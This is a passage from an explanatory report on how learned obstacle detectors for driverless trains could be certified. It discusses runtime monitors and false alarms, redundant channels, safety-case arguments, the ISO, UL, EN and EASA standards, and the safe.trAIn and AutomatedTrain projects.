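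Detecting poor-quality images is a simpler task, but it still produces many false alarms. Cino and colleagues combined several measures of sharpness into one score to find blurred skin images. Dermatologists had called only 18 of the images poor. One threshold caught 11 of these (61.1%) and rejected 25.9% of the good images. A stricter threshold caught 15 (83.3%) but rejected 36.8% of the good images.

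Cao and colleagues' model predicted fairly well which objects both detectors would miss. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of such objects it found with the share of its predictions that were right. But the model used each object's type, size and distance, taken from human annotations. A train has no such information about an obstacle its detectors have missed, so this score does not show how well a monitor would work in operation.

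### Needless stops

A false alarm makes the train brake unnecessarily. From 120 km/h, at the deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared used earlier, stopping takes about 48 seconds, and somebody may then have to inspect the track remotely before the train can continue. Researchers often compare monitors at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. If the train passes a new scene every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, a monitor that rejects 5% of familiar scenes would stop it 18 times an hour. To limit needless stops to one in 100 hours, the monitor must reject no more than one familiar scene in 36,000.

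Lowering the number of false alarms lets more errors through. Suppose a monitor scores each scene, and the scores follow one bell curve for correctly classified scenes and another of the same width for misclassified ones. The curves are far enough apart that a threshold that flags 5% of correct scenes misses 5% of errors. If the railway raises the threshold until only one correct scene in 36,000 triggers a stop, the monitor misses about 77% of errors. With a classifier that misclassifies 2% of scenes, undetected errors then occur in 1.5% of scenes instead of 0.1%.

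Rare errors also make most alarms false. Suppose a classifier gets one scene in 10,000 wrong, and the monitor flags 95% of those scenes and 5% of the rest. In a million scenes, it would raise about 95 correct alarms and 50,000 false ones. Staff who have to check about 500 alarms to find one real error will probably stop checking carefully.

Redundant channels also cause needless stops, because the freight train brakes whenever any one of its six channels reports an obstacle. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that this kind of voting may produce too many false alarms to be practical for pedestrian detection. If each channel raises a false alarm in one scene in 10,000, a train with one channel stops needlessly about every 28 hours, and a train with six independent channels about every five hours. Dependence between the channels makes joint misses more likely, but it also reduces needless stops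 when false alarms coincide.

Requiring two channels to agree before the train brakes would remove most independent false alarms, but the train would also ignore any obstacle that only one channel detects. With six independent channels that each miss 4%, the probability of a dangerous miss per demand would rise from 4 in a billion to about 6 in 10 million. This is still within the limit of 1.2 in a million, but only if the channels are independent.

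## What safety cases and standards accept in place of perfection

Before a railway can run a train with a learned obstacle detector, it has to convince an assessor that the detector's remaining errors are tolerable. It does this with a safety case, a document that explains why a system is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues define a safety case as applying to one use in one stated environment.

### From a claim to its evidence

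A safety case starts with a broad claim, which engineers divide into narrower claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning that divides them, evidence, context, and assumptions. The diagram makes missing support easier to spot, though it doesn't make the reasoning valid.

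Suppose the top claim is that a detector is safe enough for freight trains at up to 120 km/h on a particular line. A much simplified argument, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption left over |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD describes the conditions on the line | Site surveys, weather records | The surveyors overlooked nothing important |
| Missing fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000 is safe enough | Hazard analysis of the whole train | The estimate of how often obstacles occur is right |
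| The training images are suitable | Data reviews, coverage of the situations in the ODD | The list of situations includes the differences that affect the network |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 10,000 | 29,956 independent test encounters without a miss | Test encounters have the same mix as real ones |
| The evidence stays valid in service | Runtime monitor, records of missed obstacles | The monitor recognises relevant changes, and staff find out about misses |

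Real safety cases can be very long. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, mention a published argument for a pedestrian-braking system that is huge even though the system's operational design domain (ODD) is very restricted. They find it unclear whether the argument is complete.

### Assumptions of perfection that nobody writes down

A safety case rarely states that a network generalises perfectly, but some common steps in the argument are valid only if it does. One is to call the test data complete because it includes every situation on a list, such as a person at dusk near a level crossing. Developers can check that the images cover the list, but to conclude that the detector always finds people in that situation, they must also assume that if it is right on the tested images, it is right on all other images of the same situation.

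Engineers may also copy the measured error rate into the hazard analysis. That rate is a good estimate of the rate in use only if the test images are representative, and even then it has random error. For example, 299 tests with no misses give a measured rate of zero but rule out only rates of 1% and above, so an engineer who enters zero in the analysis is assuming a perfect detector.

A strict development process can lead to the same mistake. Gleirscher and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could combine into a missed obstacle. They leave out design faults in the voters, sensors and power supplies because they require the strictest software process for these parts. Railway engineers normally reason this way about conventional software, but applying the same reasoning to a network's weights would give misclassifications a probability of zero. Gleirscher and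 colleagues avoid this by applying it only to the program that runs the network and giving the trained network its own miss rate.

Zhao and colleagues' argument for "possible perfection" has a related gap. They suggest that an assessor might have some confidence that a network's estimation and approximation errors are zero, and cite research on finding the best possible weights. But that research, by Simon Du and colleagues, is about reaching the lowest possible error on the training data. Cheng and colleagues call this perfect training, and a program that only stores its training images also achieves it.

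Finally, a safety case may include the claim that a monitor stops the train whenever the network is unreliable. This assumes that the network makes no mistakes on any image the monitor accepts.

### Two published arguments for a network

Zhao and colleagues' top-level claim is that the network is sufficiently safe. They divide it into claims about separate properties and develop only the one about reliability, leaving robustness, interpretability and others for later. The required error rate has to come from the wider system. A regulator might set it, or engineers might derive it from human performance, for instance by requiring the system to be 100 times safer than the average driver. If a second channel backs up the network, the network can be allowed to fail more often, but Zhao and colleagues consider how much more often an open problem, because a hard input may cause both channels to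 fail.

Development work first gives the assessor some confidence that the error rate is below a limit. Failure-free operation then raises that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference. A further claim covers monitoring, which checks whether the assumptions from the development stage still hold.

Formal proofs illustrate the first stage. In a simple example, all inputs lie on a line and are equally likely. A verifier proves local robustness for a stretch around each tested input that the network classifies correctly, and together these stretches cover 99.9% of the line. The error rate is then at most 0.1%, provided that the verifier has no faults and the correct label never changes within a stretch. If the assessor is 90% sure that both assumptions hold, the 0.1% limit holds with 90% confidence.

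The remaining doubt has a large effect. If the assumptions fail, the proofs place no limit on the error rate, so the assessor's probability of an error on the next input could be as high as

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10%

The first stage is harder still for photographs, because robustness proofs around test images cover almost none of the images a camera could record.

Zhao and colleagues refer readers to Burton's work for a longer list of such assumptions. In Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), the argument starts with perfect generalisation written as a formula:

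for every input i, M(i) = S(i)

Here M(i) is the trained model's output and S(i) is the specified answer. They weaken this in three steps. First, the model has to meet stated guarantees only on inputs that satisfy stated assumptions, for example that a pedestrian has a minimum size in the image and that objects hide no more than a certain share of the body. Then it has to do so only with a required probability. The last step adds the evidence:

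if the score on a sample exceeds its target, then the guarantees hold with the required probability

Burton and colleagues say that developers must show that a test sample can reveal relevant faults, that it is representative, that the score correlates with real performance, and that the result holds across the whole input domain even when nobody knows the causes of failure. They conclude that an ordinary test set is weak on all four points. For example, it probably shares the biases of the training data and may contain none of the critical rare cases.

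They also tested pedestrians whose legs are hidden. In a network trained on street scenes, they found ten internal channels that respond to the lower body. With the legs visible, each channel was active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians. With the lower half masked, this fell to between 5% and 25%. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence. The experiment doesn't show how many more people the network misses when their legs are hidden, but testers can use it to decide which images to collect.

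Burton and colleagues identify six points at which a safety case needs a separate argument for confidence, including the operational design domain (ODD), the performance target, the training and the test data. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they do not combine the remaining doubts into a probability. This makes their argument easier to write, since few assessors could defend a figure such as 90%, but it leaves open how much doubt is too much.

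### What the standards ask for

The standards differ in whether they set a number, prescribe a process or require an argument:

| Document | Number | Main requirement | Inputs nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Developers set and justify their own target | Search for hazardous scenarios and an argument about the remaining risk | The main subject |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | None | Process that produces an assurance argument | Treated as possible shortcomings of the AI's output |
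| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | None | Safety case | The safety case must address them, with feedback from operation |
| EN 50128 and EN 50129 (railways) | Hazard rates | Process for software, safety case for the system | No method for learned functions |
| EASA's guidance (aviation) | Performance that suits the risk | Process called learning assurance | Declared operating limits, monitoring for drift |

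ISO 21448 (current edition 2022) covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. If a detector misses grey tarpaulins, that is an unknown hazardous scenario until a tester finds it. Developers can then retrain the network or change the ODD. They must make the group of unknown hazardous scenarios small enough to be tolerable, but they don't have to show that it is empty. Sahu and Carlan note that the standard requires test data that approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

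ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. Zeller and Schnitzer describe its four phases as choosing the type of AI, collecting data, analysing safety, and verification. They point out that it doesn't specify the AI safety requirements themselves. A developer who follows the whole process must therefore still justify the acceptable miss rate.

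UL 4600, from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, contains long checklists of topics for the safety case. It allows the safety case to cover errors caused by imperfect training. The standard is meant for all kinds of autonomous products, although Gleirscher and colleagues expect that its examples, mainly from cars, may need revision for trains.

EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 as the railway software standard in 2023. It mentions AI, but Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no guidance in it on when developers may use AI or how to certify it. They explain that the usual software rules don't fit because a reviewer can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it implements, but can't do this for a single weight. As a partial remedy, they propose dividing the operational design domain into very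 small parts and training, testing and specifying the expected behaviour for each. This would give assessors something to check, though it again assumes that performance is similar within each part.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for AI in aircraft and air traffic management. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) explains that their central idea is learning assurance, the counterpart of the development process for conventional flight software. Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements on the way down and tests on the way up. In 2020, a joint project of the company Daedalean and EASA extended the V to a W, adding strokes for collecting data, training the model and verifying the training. Engineers then install the model on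 its final hardware and verify it again.

EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and how they verified that the model generalises well enough. Applicants should also explain how they will detect declining performance and unexpected behaviour in service. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk, but the agency insists that AI must not lower the expected level of safety.

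How to verify generalisation is less clear. EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) sought "quantifiable guarantees" for it, and a later EASA document still calls for research into practicable ways to comply. The operational design domain (ODD) is also central to learning assurance, but according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers get no further guidance on how to define it.

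These rules are still drafts. EASA published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025 and a proposed third issue of its guidance in June 2026. The 2025 proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual fields of aviation.

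### Why EN 50129 does not accept the redundant detector

The freight-train design has a formal problem as well as a statistical one. EN 50129, the safety standard for railway signalling systems, allows engineers to use redundancy against random hardware faults. If a processor fails once in 100,000 hours because a part wears out, a second processor with its own power supply will probably still be working.

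Software and training errors are systematic, meaning the same input produces the same error every time. A second copy of a program therefore repeats the mistake of the first. For this reason, the railway standards deal with systematic faults through the development process, which becomes stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises from 1 to 4. Gleirscher and colleagues explain that for software developed to SIL 4, engineers may neglect remaining safety-critical faults. In effect, the standards accept a strict process in place of proof that the program is perfect.

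A trained network fits neither category. Its errors are systematic, but a 4% miss rate is too high to neglect, and EN 50129 doesn't allow engineers to reduce it with a second channel. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the railway standards alone are not enough to certify the detector. They propose UL 4600 for the perception component and the railway standards for everything else.

UL 4600 removes the formal obstacle by letting engineers argue that six perception channels fail independently. The reason for the rule still applies, however, because the proposed test of essential pixels does not show that they do.

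### Whether freight trains can be certified now

Gleirscher and colleagues call their detector "already certifiable today" for low-speed freight trains. Peleska and colleagues make the same claim for metro trains on open lines. Their case depends partly on limiting the learned component to reporting obstacles. Conventional software decides when to slow down or brake, and the existing signalling system keeps trains apart, so an assessor can examine most of the train in the usual way. Peleska and colleagues describe this work as a thought experiment, and in 2023 they noted that no prototype for open lines had achieved full type certification to run without staff.

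Simon Burton, then at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) that a perfect assurance argument will never be possible at design time, so developers need to monitor performance in the field to find weaknesses in the network and wrong assumptions about the environment. Ideally, he would give the function more responsibility only as the evidence improves. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which an operator starts with restrictions and relaxes them as confidence grows.

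The two positions are compatible in principle, because certification does not require a perfect argument, but they differ in how much an assessor must know before the first train runs. The Bremen argument requires a joint miss rate of about 1.2 in a million demands from the start, so it relies on independence. If that assumption is wrong, monitoring will reveal it only after the detector has missed obstacles. Suppose 1,000 trains each face two demands a day, and hard obstacles raise the joint miss rate to 89 in a million, as in the earlier example. The fleet would miss about 65 obstacles a year, compared with about one at the tolerable rate.

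Monitoring also has to detect those misses, and some never appear in the log. Burton's position is more convincing on whether the design-time argument is complete, but field monitoring can supply part of the safety evidence only if early operation is safe for other reasons, such as low speed or a human observer.

### How far safe.trAIn got

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for a driverless regional train. European law offers three ways to show that a railway risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find that no accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning. Zeller (2025) reports that the project chose comparison, aiming to be as good overall as a human driver, and set a target of 1% probability of failure on demand.

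This target is far easier to meet than the Bremen one, in which Gleirscher and colleagues allow 10^-7 dangerous misses per hour. If a train had to detect an obstacle twice a day, a 1% miss rate would mean one miss every 50 days, more than 8,000 times the Bremen limit. Zeller explains that regional trains rarely meet obstacles, which narrows the gap. But a 1% miss rate would satisfy the Bremen limit only if a train met no more than one obstacle in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. Both groups cite the same earlier project, ATO-Risk, in support.

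Whether testing is feasible depends largely on the target. Showing a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a miss, whereas showing that the Bremen limit is met takes 2.5 million. The performance of human drivers doesn't determine what the target should be. Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, but this isn't a detection rate because it includes obstacles that drivers saw too late to stop.

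The project based its safety case on a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, following the method of *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). Engineers translate each concern into checkable requirements, then collect evidence that the system meets them. Experts have to set many of the thresholds by judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that such lists may be incomplete, so addressing every listed concern would still not prove that the detector is safe.

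The project built an example safety case, limited to certain functions, and had it assessed. Zeller and Schnitzer report that suitable methods exist for many of the concerns, but that the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with these four:

- **Synthetic data:** no known method sufficiently shows that results on artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Corner cases:** developers need a way to find the difficult cases in the ODD, and a reliable detector of unfamiliar scenes during operation.
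- **Uncertainty:** the project did not address this concern.
- **Data drift:** methods for detecting changes in service exist, but the project did not apply them.

The concern about corner cases is the closest to perfect generalisation, since it is about whether the network is still right where testers have few images or none. The project developed a prototype monitor that flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as objects outside the ODD it had been given. These detections are encouraging, but they do not show how often the monitor would miss such objects.

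Another experiment tested whether a network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rails" and "human on rails". Both were relevant to its "obstacle" class in one layer, but their scores were identical. Zeller attributes this to the network relying on context common to both. If so, it may have learned a shortcut like those in the background experiments, and a good test score could hide it.

The safe.trAIn project ended in March 2025 (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, *Safe.trAIn*, 2025). According to DIN's *safe train*, the partners validated the driverless system as a concept in a virtual test field, so the project did not lead to an approved train. It contributed to standards through specifications that VDE initiated for terminology and for describing an operational design domain (ODD). In April 2025, Zeller still classed automatic trains in open environments as research and development, with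 no product available.

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, is fitting two prototype trains for driverless trips to and from their parking tracks. Digitale Schiene Deutschland says the project aims to demonstrate technical feasibility, with results to be presented at the InnoTrans 2026 trade fair. The trains carry no passengers and travel at up to 40 km/h. The signalling system fully supervises them, so their obstacle detection does not have to prevent collisions with other trains. At the deceleration used earlier, a train stops from 40 km/h in about 88 metres, compared with 794 metres from 120 km/h, so the detector can work at much shorter distances, where a person fills far more of the image.
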